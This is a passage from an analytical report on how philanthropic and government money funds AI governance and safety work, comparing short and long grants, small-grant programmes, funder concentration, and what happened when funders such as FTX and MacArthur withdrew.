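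Some advocates do receive core funding from governments. The European Union, together with a group of neighbouring states, pays the running costs of ANEC, the consumer body that brings AI specialists into standards committees. It does so because consumers, unlike companies, can't afford to send experts to these committees. Governments can provide such funding when they accept that a decision needs input from another side, but few have done so for AI.

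### Multi-year programmes and pooled funds

In July 2026, the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year programme on emerging technology and security that aims to give $100 million through 2031. It covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI, so AI governance will get only part of the money. Its three priorities are protecting critical infrastructure, reducing the security risks of new technologies, and helping American states and other governments write rules for them. Universities, think tanks and advocacy groups anywhere in the world are eligible.

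The programme covers several things that governments leave out, especially work between countries. It is still a modest commitment for Hewlett, averaging $20 million a year, about 3% of the $600 million to $700 million that the foundation gives annually, according to Poddtoppen's *Amber Miller, President of the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*.

The Hewlett Foundation began with $10 million of exploratory grants early in 2026 and planned another $10 million by the end of the year. Its April release lists 13 recipients of the first $10 million (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The major grants went to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University. Most of the other recipients are large and well known, such as RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and the Council on Foreign Relations, but they also include the AI Now Institute, a persistent critic of big technology companies.

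A five-year programme can make shorter grants. Hewlett's last grant to CSET before this programme was for 12 months. The programme's end date mostly indicates that organisations will still be able to apply for funding in 2030, so an applicant should ask how long its own grant would last.

#### Pooled funds

MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced that ten American foundations would spend that sum over five years. In a pooled fund, several donors share one staff and one application process. A foundation that knows the arts well but knows little about AI can take part without hiring its own AI specialists, and a grantee can write one application instead of applying to each donor separately.

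Members grant some of the money directly rather than through the pool. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists "aligned" grants of this kind, including $2 million for AI Now's work on national security. This $10 million, the first $18 million of joint grants announced by the Ford Foundation, and a $10 million open call add up to about $38 million, or 8% of the $500 million total. Other members have probably made aligned grants too, so the share is probably higher, but most of the total is still only pledged.

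Humanity AI (2026) opened the $10 million call in September for projects in education, work and the arts that the affected communities lead themselves. The conditions in Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) are generous in some respects:

- Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last up to three years.
- Where feasible, the fund pays the whole grant at the start, which spares a small group from waiting for instalments.
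- Applicants must be American charities or have one as a sponsor, and the work must focus on communities in the United States.
- Projects that only do research are ineligible.

Humanity AI's call would be well suited to a union that wants to negotiate limits on workplace surveillance, but not to a think tank comparing international rules for advanced AI. It therefore fills the funding gap for advocacy but not the one for international work. Humanity AI's other grants do include policy research.

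The European AI & Society Fund works on a smaller scale. Besides the renewals described earlier, it wants to raise at least €10 million for a new initiative, set out in its *Four programmes to shape AI*. So far it has awarded about €2.85 million. Most of that, €2 million, went to the 15 accountability grants already mentioned, which involve 35 organisations. Another €400,000 pays for urgent work on how countries apply the AI Act, in grants of up to €60,000, and €450,000 supports eight fellows who study market power in AI. Governments would be reluctant to fund some of the accountability projects, because they include complaints and lawsuits that public agencies may have to answer.

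### Funding alongside a government

Some donors have put money into a government programme instead of building their own. The British institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems do what their operators intend. It can distribute up to £27 million, according to the minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). According to Manifund, the project's backers include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Canada's AI Safety Institute is also a partner, so the project works across borders more easily than AI Forge does.

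Donors get the institute's technical staff and its access to AI companies, which a new foundation would take years to match, and researchers can apply through a single call for proposals. But the backers have not published how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether taxpayers, foundations or companies pay for most of the project. This makes it hard to judge whose priorities the project reflects.

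Co-funding is also limited to work the government is willing to support. The project pays for technical research, which ministers, companies and foundations can all comfortably support. The same partners seem unlikely to jointly fund a lawsuit against a ministry, or a campaign for stricter rules on the companies in the consortium. Foundations that put all their money into such partnerships would do little for the groups that public funding leaves out.

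### Bridge grants after cuts

When a government cancels a grant, a foundation can pay for a few months of work while the recipient looks for other funding or waits for a court ruling. In April 2025 the Mellon Foundation, which later helped found Humanity AI, gave $15 million to state humanities councils that had lost about $65 million from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The Spencer Foundation and several partners offered up to $25,000 each to education researchers who had lost NSF grants.

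Neither scheme was designed for AI governance, but both show what bridge grants can do. Mellon's gift replaced less than a quarter of the lost money. Spencer's maximum grant would pay a junior researcher for perhaps four months, or let a team finish analysing data it had already collected. Such a grant can be excellent value if three years of work would otherwise be lost, but it is poor value if no other funder is likely to appear, because the team will break up a few months later anyway.

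Bridge grants also disrupt foundations' plans. A foundation that spends 5% of its assets a year can raise that to 6% in an emergency, but if it keeps its budget fixed, each bridge grant means one fewer grant to someone else.

### Paying for people who work in government

Foundations can also pay for expertise inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and the need grew after Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In AI, the best-known programme is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows to work full-time in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks, typically for a year or two. Horizon pays the fellows, so a congressional office with a tight budget gets a specialist at no cost.

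In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon's fellows, some of whom worked in offices that were drafting AI policy. Critics told Politico that this gave one billionaire's foundation an unusual route into lawmaking. They argued that Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks was drawing attention away from present harms such as discrimination. They also argued that its preferred policies, such as licences for advanced AI, could protect leading companies from competition. Some of those companies had personal or financial ties to Open Philanthropy's leaders and donors.

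Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda and didn't tell fellows what to work on. Fellows take instructions from the office where they work, so this is a good response to the suggestion that a funder could give them orders, but it doesn't fully address the criticism about selection. If a programme mainly attracts people who already worry about catastrophic risk, Congress will hear more about that risk even if nobody tells fellows what to say.

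Going without fellows may be worse, though, because an office that can't afford an AI specialist will often rely on lobbyists instead, most of whom work for companies. The simplest remedies are for offices to disclose who pays their fellows and for donors with different views to share the cost. The best remedy is for Congress to pay for its own specialists, but it would have to vote for the money.

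### Can foundations fill the gap?

The answer depends heavily on which gap one means. The budgets compare as follows:

| Source | Money announced | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, all sciences | $8.75 billion for 2026 | $8.75 billion |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million over four years, plus £120 million with no stated period | £60 million (about $80 million) before the addition |
| CAISI | $10 million to $11 million for 2026 | $10 million to $11 million |
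| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $100 million |
| Hewlett's new programme | $100 million over five years, including biotechnology and quantum computing | $20 million |

The largest AI safety funders give much more than the two foundation programmes in the table. The 13 funders in Manifund's digest expected to give about $1.85 billion in total in 2026. That figure overstates AI governance funding because it counts some money twice, most recipients do other kinds of work such as technical research, and the largest item, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, is for catastrophic risks in general.

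Even so, $1.85 billion is less than 40% of the $4.75 billion the administration wants to cut from the NSF's budget. Foundations can't replace a large public research system, and governments would be wrong to assume they will.

Funding independent AI governance would take much less money. Humanity AI and Hewlett together plan to give $120 million a year, which would cover the full costs of about 46 organisations the size of the earlier $2.6 million example. Much of that money will go to other subjects, but the total is large enough to sustain a healthy group of independent organisations. The main obstacle is how funders divide the money. For example, a think tank in Nairobi can't apply to Humanity AI's open call.

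#### Does private money displace public money?

There is little sign so far that governments spend less on AI governance because foundations already pay for it. In Britain, the Treasury raised the AI Security Institute's funding in the same year that private donors were expanding the Alignment Project. In the United States, the administration asked to more than double CAISI's budget while philanthropy was growing fast. When Obernolte withdrew the $100 million amendment, he cited uncertainty about CAISI's needs and did not suggest that foundations would cover them. But both governments had other reasons to spend more, above all the rapid progress of AI, so they might have spent even more without the donors.

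Privately funded work can also attract public money by showing that an approach works. In early 2023 the nonprofit ARC Evals (now METR) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. That November, Britain set up its institute to do similar tests. Nobody can show that the nonprofit's work led to the institute, but it had given officials a working example.

Foundations can also fund advocacy for public spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, published the House members' letter asking for more money for NIST. If Congress grants the administration's request, CAISI will gain $17 million a year, nearly as much as Hewlett's programme will spend annually. A foundation that wants more testing of AI models may therefore achieve more by funding such advocacy than by paying for the tests, though this is risky because Congress may refuse.

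#### Who answers for the priorities?

In *AI Governance Gap Needs Oversight* (RealClearPolicy, 2026), the Hewlett Foundation's president, Amber Miller, argues that government moves too slowly and industry too fast for either to manage AI's risks alone. Miller says independent institutions have expertise that doesn't depend on either, and can bring together people whom a polarised debate has left out. Miller adds that philanthropy can do much to help because of its long-term focus and charitable purpose.

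Miller is persuasive about the need for independent expertise, but less so about foundations' fitness to choose it. Experts who are independent of government and industry can still depend on their funder. Some of Hewlett's recipients are also close to government. RAND does much of its work under federal contracts, and a former secretary of state directs the Hoover Institution. These institutions may be well suited to national security research, but they don't obviously represent the people Miller says the debate has left out.

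The political theorist Rob Reich makes a more basic objection in *Just Giving* (2018), which implies that the independence Miller values is also the main problem. A large foundation uses private wealth to influence public life, but voters can't remove its board and customers can't take their business elsewhere. The public also helps to pay for that influence, because donors get tax relief on what they give.

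Reich still sees a role for foundations. Because they answer to so few people, they can try things that a government wouldn't risk and wait many years for results. If an experiment works, elected governments can decide whether to adopt it. That defence fits a new testing method or a new kind of institute, but it is weaker when a foundation pays indefinitely for something the public has never agreed to, or when so few funders exist that they decide which risks get attention.

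Government funding can be larger than foundation funding and open to public scrutiny. The $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed for CAISI would match Hewlett's entire five-year programme every year, and Congress could question CAISI's director about the spending. But political control can also narrow what an institute studies, as the changes at the Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute show, and ministers may exclude real problems such as bias.

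Foundations can become somewhat more accountable without waiting for a law. They can publish the reasons for their decisions, including rejections, and let outsiders help make them. Humanity AI's open call lets communities design the projects, but the foundations chose the three issue areas and will decide who gets the money.

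## When are short or project grants the better choice?

When three former civil servants ask a foundation to back a new AI policy group, the foundation can read their past work and call people who know them, but it can't yet tell whether they will hire well or whether ministers will listen to them. A one-year grant lets the foundation find out, and costs a third as much as a three-year one. The evaluators of the Think Tank Initiative thought nobody could have predicted which of the weaker institutes it funded would succeed, so a foundation has good reason to see some of a new group's work before paying for the later years.

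Short grants also make it easier for a funder to end its support. A foundation that cancels a three-year grant after 14 months has to defend the decision to the recipient and its own board, so it may let a disappointing grant run to the end. With a one-year grant, it only has to decline a renewal, and the recipient's staff have known the end date from the start.

Project grants suit work that has a natural end. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) describes a researcher who wanted $8,000 to $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two of Manifund's regrantors, experts who each get a budget to give away, quickly provided $9,000, and other donors added more. The survey came out in December 2024. A glossy version for policymakers never appeared, but the funders had committed only to this project, not to several years of salary.

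### Keeping money free and spreading it widely

AI policy changes unexpectedly, and a funder that has promised its whole budget for three years can't respond. The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures could offer about $10 million in their *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* call only because they had money they hadn't already committed.

This is a better argument for holding some money back than for keeping every grant short. A foundation that spends $30 million a year could put $25 million into three-year grants, start a third of them each year, and leave $5 million uncommitted. It would need a firm rule to protect the $5 million. The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* describes a programme that was meant to take applications on a rolling basis, with three cut-off dates, but had to close after the fund spent the entire budget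 in the first round.

Small grants also let a funder back more approaches. In 2025 the European AI & Society Fund distributed €2.4 million of new money and looked for groups working on AI in areas as different as healthcare, migration and consumer rights. The same sum could have paid for one mid-sized think tank for a year or so. Funding work in each area makes sense when nobody knows which will matter most. The risk is that every grant is too small to change anything, since a group with one employee can respond to a consultation but will struggle to follow a bill through parliament.

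### A worked example

Suppose a year of funding costs 1 and produces work worth 3 if the organisation is good and 0 if it is weak. The funder can commit to three years at once, or it can pay for one year, review the work, and pay for two more only if the review is favourable. The review is right 90% of the time.

If half of the candidates are good, committing for all three years costs 3 and produces 4.5 per candidate on average, a net gain of 1.5. With staging, the first year costs 1 and produces 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. The review then passes 45% of candidates correctly and 5% by mistake. Over the next two years, each good organisation that passes yields a net gain of 4 and each weak one a net loss of 2, which adds 1.8 and subtracts 0.1 per original candidate. Staging therefore nets 2.2 per candidate, which is clearly better than the 1.5 from committing at the start.

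It stops being better when most candidates are good:

| Share of candidates that are good | Net gain from committing | Net gain from staging | Share of rejected candidates that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 3.56 | 21% |
| 90% | 5.1 | 4.92 | 50% |

The last column shows why. When nearly all candidates are good, the review finds few weak organisations to stop funding, and half of those it turns down deserved the money. The two methods do equally well when about 82% of candidates are good. So a funder should stage its grants to untested groups and make long-term commitments to proven ones. Coefficient Giving's practice of starting new grantees on one- or two-year grants fits this advice, but putting an institute with a ten-year record through the same annual review as a start-up does not.

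So far the example assumes that insecurity does no harm. In the half-good case, staging is still better unless insecurity cuts output by more than about 17%, or roughly six months of work in three years. The staff departures and lost planning time described earlier could reach that level in a bad case, but probably not in an ordinary one. The frequency of reviews also matters. In this example, the funder reviews once, after the first year, and then commits for two years. If only the first year is insecure, output that year would have to fall by 47% before committing to all three years at the start became the better choice. With a review every year, a much smaller fall in annual output would be enough.

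The 90% accuracy figure is harder to defend, because a review of a one-year grant has to start after seven to nine months, when a new policy group has little to show. If the review is right only 75% of the time, a 7% loss of output is enough to cancel the benefit of staging. At 67%, staging has no benefit even without that loss. A funder could give new policy groups two years before the first serious review, which would cost more but give reviewers something to judge.

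The example also treats a dollar saved as worth a dollar, but a funder short of money may have far better uses for it. If each dollar saved would produce more than $1.50 of value elsewhere, staging is the better choice even when 90% of candidates are good. Committing early makes most sense for funders with plenty of money and few strong organisations to fund.

### Does fast AI progress favour short grants?

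Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, may arrive within the next few years. If so, some new institutions will mature too late to influence decisions that governments make in the next year or two. For those decisions, funders would do better to give project grants to established groups that officials already trust, for specific work such as drafting amendments to a bill.

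Short timelines also make delay more harmful. If 36 months remain and an organisation loses five of them waiting for a renewal, that is 14% of its remaining time. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) cites a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. On that view, starting a safety project three months earlier is very valuable.

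Learning is also worth less, because a funder can act on a review only in the years that remain after it. If the worked example covered two years instead of three, the advantage of staging would fall from 0.7 to 0.35, and a 12% loss of output would cancel it. A funder who is confident that little time remains therefore has less reason to spend a third of it finding out which grantees to trust.

Coefficient Giving takes short timelines seriously and has the most money to act on them, but it has tried to decide faster rather than move to one-year grants. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute led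 by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

Coefficient Giving also argues that money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. This is a reason to pay early, but a funder can do that and still make a long commitment, which allows the recipient to hire on better terms.

Donors should also be cautious about long promises if their wealth could fall sharply before the money is due. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some of the field's main donors have much of their wealth invested in AI. A donor in that position shouldn't promise money for 2029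 that exists only as shares. The recipient, however, would want as much as possible in the bank now. The donor can address both concerns by setting the full sum aside in cash when it makes the grant.

### Small grants in 2026

The largest experiment with small grants is BlueDot Impact's. By 1 November 2026, Manifund counted 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them from that year, an average of about $7,200. That count leaves out a newer programme for starting organisations. BlueDot's *Grants* gives slightly later totals for each programme:

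| Programme | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants, up to $20,000 | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,000 |
| Media Grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants, for new projects and organisations | 19 | $1.5 million | $79,000 |

More than nine in ten are Rapid Grants. BlueDot looks for work already under way that is held up by a single specific cost, according to an earlier announcement, *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. The terms are those of a simple project grant. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* says recipients must spend the money on the agreed purpose, get written approval for important changes, and send a short report within 60 days of finishing. These terms are about right for $3,200. If the project fails, the funder has lost little money and learned something about the recipient.

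The programme mostly tests people and rarely tests organisations. Only 19 of the grants were for starting a project or organisation, and some of those are in biosecurity. BlueDot also can't send funds to some countries, including India and China. Its own three-year core grant helps pay the people who read the applications.

*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which introduced a public database of AI safety projects, makes the main argument for such programmes, which is that big funders are good at large grants, repeat grants and people they already know, but miss many small projects and independent researchers. The site's first round, in July 2026, confirmed the demand. According to Manifund, it gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of $30,303. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications, so at least 58 of those got nothing. A success rate of under 6% is hard on applicants,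 and a small budget will always produce one if the form is easy and the call is open to everyone.

Small funders may struggle to predict which projects will succeed. Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores* is unusually useful evidence because it reviews a whole round of small awards for forecasting projects, including the failures. Three projects accounted for almost all of the value. The scorer had initially thought one was promising, doubted that another would ever ship anything, and thought the third looked like a scam. The scorer also concluded that the round's investors were probably not very good at picking winners. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, a regrantor admits to having been "pretty wrong" to expect that a wide professional network would help in choosing people.

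If a few projects produce nearly all the value and nobody can spot them in advance, a funder should make many small grants and then give much more to the projects that work. The evidence comes from one reviewer's scores in a neighbouring field, so it isn't strong, though it is better than a list of successes.

### Timaeus, Resolution and the trouble with success stories

Small funders cite Timaeus more often than any other success story. It studies how structure forms inside AI models during training, and it began as a six-month project. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave it about $143,000, its first money for research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $455,000 that autumn, and both continued to support it in 2024. Coefficient Giving made two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. In June 2026, Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment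 research organisation that then received $160 million.

*When you donate can matter more than where* treats this as an investment. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, a 53-fold return on the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. On that basis, Manifund's $143,000 became $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given away in total.

The estimate depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess. It also counts the whole $160 million, although $52 million is conditional. Without that $52 million, the return falls to 36 times and the $143,000 becomes about $5.2 million, which only just covers the regranting budget. More importantly, the later grant shows that Coefficient Giving expects good research from Resolution, but not that anyone has made AI safer.

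Richardson, who worked at Manifund, thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding even without the first grant. Timaeus's founder said that the early money let the team start months sooner, and that having public backers helped persuade other funders. So the grant probably bought some months of research and a little credibility, which is good value for $143,000 but far less than a 53-fold return.

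A second example is closer to AI governance. In 2023 and 2024 regrantors gave $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology that two people were running part-time on $35,000 a year. According to Richardson, one regrantor had noticed that other philanthropists were afraid to get involved with the subject. Since the first grant, ChinaTalk's Substack audience has grown from 26,000 to 51,000, and it was among the first in the West to cover the Chinese AI company DeepSeek seriously. Small, fast grants are best at supporting work like this that other funders avoid, though ChinaTalk was already good and might have grown without the money.

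Stories like these are weak evidence because Manifund chose them after seeing the results. Suppose each small grant has a 2% chance of a spectacular success, purely by luck. A funder that makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of at least one such success. To judge the programme, one would need to know how all of its grants turned out.

Resolution's own grant is a better model for other funders than Timaeus's path to it. The funder has committed $108 million, so Resolution can hire and pay well. The other $52 million depends on how successfully it hires and how much computing power it needs. The conditions concern whether Resolution can use more money, which both sides can judge fairly easily, and they avoid a yearly review of its research quality. A smaller funder could copy this structure by promising a think tank two years of salaries and funding a third researcher once it has recruited the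 first two.

### Why do funders keep grants short even when they prefer long ones?

The research suggests that most funders haven't weighed these considerations at all. If they had done so carefully, one would expect long core grants to go to their proven grantees and short ones to the rest. Buteau, Marotta and colleagues (2020), in *New Attitudes, Old Practices*, surveyed 168 chief executives of American foundations for the Center for Effective Philanthropy just before the pandemic. Of these, 63% favoured giving multi-year core funding to more of their grantees. But among foundations that already gave some, only 17% expected to give more in the next year, and among those that gave none, only 23% expected to start. In the Center's records for the previous ten years, 57% of grants were multi-year and 21% were core, but just 12.4% were both.

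Buteau and colleagues found no widespread obstacle to making multi-year core grants. Only six chief executives gave their board as a reason for not making them, though some people had told the researchers that boards were to blame. One of the six said, "We do not want to tie the hands of future boards." The programme officers who replied were keener on these grants than the chief executives believed, although others had blamed them too. Of the 109 foundations that made such grants or were about to, only 21 reported any barrier. Ten leaders of community foundations had a real constraint, because these foundations often control little of the money they hold. Most of the other foundations that gave no multi-year core funding said it didn't fit their approach.

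The explanation nonprofit leaders gave most often, at 29%, was that foundations don't trust them and want to keep control.

Foundations may also keep making short grants because most of the benefits of a long grant go to the recipient. Of 20 aspects of their work, chief executives most often thought single-year grants were better for only one, the foundation's flexibility to respond to new opportunities. No one at a foundation gets into trouble for leaving grant terms unchanged, and few staff know how to change them. Only 20% of programme officers had received training on which grantees should get multi-year grants.

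The gap between attitude and practice may also be smaller than it looks, since chief executives can endorse long grants in a survey without having to make them. Only 28% of those surveyed replied, and those who like long grants were probably more willing to respond. The Ford Foundation, which strongly supports such grants, paid for the study.

The pandemic forced many foundations to loosen their terms, but not always permanently. Devex's *Foundations might scrap some practices adopted during the pandemic* reports that many leaders in a later survey of about 300 foundations by the Center were unsure how long they would keep changes such as more unrestricted funding.

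Funders may do better to set a minimum share for core funding than simply to prefer it. The Ford Foundation (2026) announced on 9 November that at least half of its annual programme grantmaking would be core funding for three to five years. That may not be an increase, since the core funding share of Ford's grants outside BUILD had already reached nearly 80%, though the two figures may measure different things. The rule's main value is that it binds staff who join later. It also leaves up to half the budget for short and project grants, which is a sensible amount for testing new grantees.

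### Does the shortage of grantmakers favour fewer, longer grants?

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to its technical AI safety, security and field-building work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025, and says limited staff time is the main thing that stops it from doing more. In May, it expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and said that when it hired one person fewer, that money usually stayed in an account for another year.

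Critics replied that several well-known groups could each absorb another $10 million without much investigation. Coefficient Giving answered that it couldn't reassess every grantee every few months, and that some were waiting in its queue for a renewal or expansion. That is a good argument for longer grants, because an organisation with two years of funding left doesn't need to be in the queue.

For example, suppose a grantmaker has time for 24 full investigations a year and already funds 24 organisations. Suppose also that a renewal takes half as long as a first grant. If grants last one year, renewals take up half of the grantmaker's time and leave room for 12 new investigations. If grants last three years, only eight renewals fall due each year, which leaves room for 20. Longer grants can therefore leave time to make more new ones. Half of the 24 foundation leaders whom Buteau and colleagues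 interviewed about their use of long core grants said that such grants were easier and more efficient to run.

Reviews are also worse when they are hurried. Zvi (2025) says in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely on rules of thumb. In the worked example, staging was worthwhile because the review was right nine times out of ten. A funder whose reviewers are too busy to be that accurate should review less often and more carefully.

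However, the same shortage makes a bad three-year decision more likely, so it doesn't justify long grants to applicants the funder doesn't know. Those applicants still need small first grants, and a big funder doesn't have enough staff time to make them itself. One grantmaker would have to approve more than 9,000 average-sized Rapid Grants a year to give out $30 million. The obvious solution is to pass that work to BlueDot or to regrantors, provided someone checks how well they choose.

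This division of labour could leave out the groups in the middle. A policy group with four staff and a good two-year record is too big for a seed grant of $200,000 and may be too small to interest a grantmaker with $30 million to distribute. Lightcone Commons, which aims for monthly rounds, could decide quickly whether to fund such a group. But its funders commit nothing in advance and can leave at any time, so it can't promise the group funding for year three.

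## How risky is it to rely on one long-term funder?

A long core grant spares an organisation yearly renewals, but it can leave the organisation dependent on a single foundation for most of its income. If that foundation closes, runs out of money or changes its priorities, the organisation has to replace far more income than if it had several smaller grants from different funders. It may also hesitate to publish something the foundation dislikes. Both problems matter in AI safety and governance, where Coefficient Giving directs more than half of the funding included in the best public count.

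### How concentrated is the money?

That count is Manifund's bulletin of November 2026, which covers 13 funders.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| All listed funders | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| Increase in the others' giving needed to keep the total the same without it | 3.6 times | 2.2 times |

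Economists often measure concentration by squaring each funder's share and adding the results. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration. For example, four equal funders give a sum of 0.25, and 1 divided by 0.25 is four. By this measure, the money in 2025 was as concentrated as if it had come from 1.8 equal funders. The figure for 2026 is 3.0.

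Much of the improvement depends on forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the 2026 total, but that is Manifund's estimate, and by 1 November the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's 2026 share would be 62%. The 2025 share may also be slightly too high, because the table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

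The totals also cover AI safety broadly, so they don't give a figure for governance alone, and they count some money twice. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, but Coefficient Giving's own forecast of more than $1 billion for AI work excludes biosecurity. The table also leaves out the public-interest foundations. Including Humanity AI and Hewlett's new programme, which together average $120 million a year, would lower Coefficient Giving's share to 51%. A rights group in Brussels may never have applied to Coefficient Giving, and its own main funder matters far more to it than any of these percentages.

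Counting funders can also hide a shared donor. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Both men are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. An organisation with grants from all three could reasonably say it had three funders, even though every grant included Moskovitz's money.

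Coefficient Giving is trying to bring in more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. Forbes India puts those donors' commitments at over $200 million, but the two funds it says they helped start focus on lead poisoning and economic growth, not AI. Coefficient Giving's AI grants probably still depend heavily on Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

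That fortune looks unlikely to collapse suddenly. In late 2025 the couple had about $11 billion and their foundation had another $10 billion, according to Forbes India. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, so $21 billion would last about ten years at that rate, even if the investments earned nothing. The greater risk to an organisation is that the funder will drop it, or its subject, while continuing to fund the rest of the field.

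### What happens when a funder leaves?

#### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. It launched in February 2022 and had committed more than $160 million by September, much of it to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

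Grantees who had already been paid were also at risk. Under American bankruptcy law, the people winding up a failed company can sometimes recover gifts it made, to repay its creditors. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, written by a grantee, explains that recovery is fairly easy for payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy and possible for those made up to two years before. The Future Fund was under nine months old when FTX went bankrupt, so every grant it had paid fell within the two years.

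The *FTX examiner report* states that the bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. The estate's lawyers concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, though some recipients of less than $50,000 still got letters asking for money back. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024. Until then, a careful director couldn't count unspent FTX money as reserves. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, grantees should now be safe unless the estate had filed a complaint against them or they had agreed to extend the deadline.

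The recipients fared quite differently:

- Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed projects such as the careers service 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* explains that this equalled everything they had received from FTX in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the British charity, which repaid $4.2 million of the total, had quickly set its FTX money aside.
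- GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had already passed on a $1.5 million grant that came from FTX through another fund. GiveWell repaid $625,000 from its own unrestricted money, so that the estate wouldn't pursue the charities.
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and later launched Lightcone Commons, returned about half of its FTX money. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone as saying that legal fees took another 15%.
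- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, returned the full amount, as the title of *BERI returns all FTX funds* indicates.

GiveWell's case shows that regrantors can owe money they no longer have. Effective Ventures' projects raised money separately but belonged to the same two charities, so a claim over one project's grant could threaten the others. Effective Ventures has since decided to turn the projects into separate organisations.

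Lightcone then lost a second large funder when Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to support it. This time Lightcone had some warning. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million in support over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for the parts of Lightcone's work that Open Philanthropy planned to stop funding. Lightcone survived, but FTX's collapse had left it and many other organisations more reliant on the remaining large funders.

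#### MacArthur and nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation left nuclear policy in a much more orderly way. It gave the field more than $100 million between 2014 and 2020. In 2021 it announced that it would stop this funding by the end of 2023, after outside evaluators doubted that it could reach its main goal on nuclear materials. It also made final grants to help organisations adjust.

Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's philanthropic money range from about a third to nearly half, depending on the year and method. Politico reported in 2021 that some programmes got more than half of their annual budgets from the foundation. Grantees had two years to look for other donors, but there were few, and the remaining foundations were too small to make up the difference quickly. By one estimate, the field's philanthropic income would fall from about $47 million a year to about $32 million.

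Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a few months after MacArthur's announcement, so the foundation was withdrawing its money just as nuclear risk returned to the news. Long notice gave grantees time to look for other funders and cut costs gradually, but it couldn't produce a new funder of the same size. Longview Philanthropy now runs a fund for nuclear weapons policy, which shows that new donors can eventually appear. If Coefficient Giving left AI safety, the field would, on most estimates, lose a larger share of its funding than the nuclear field lost when MacArthur left.

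#### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was small but often gave people their first grant. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. Its managers closed the fund in August 2026.

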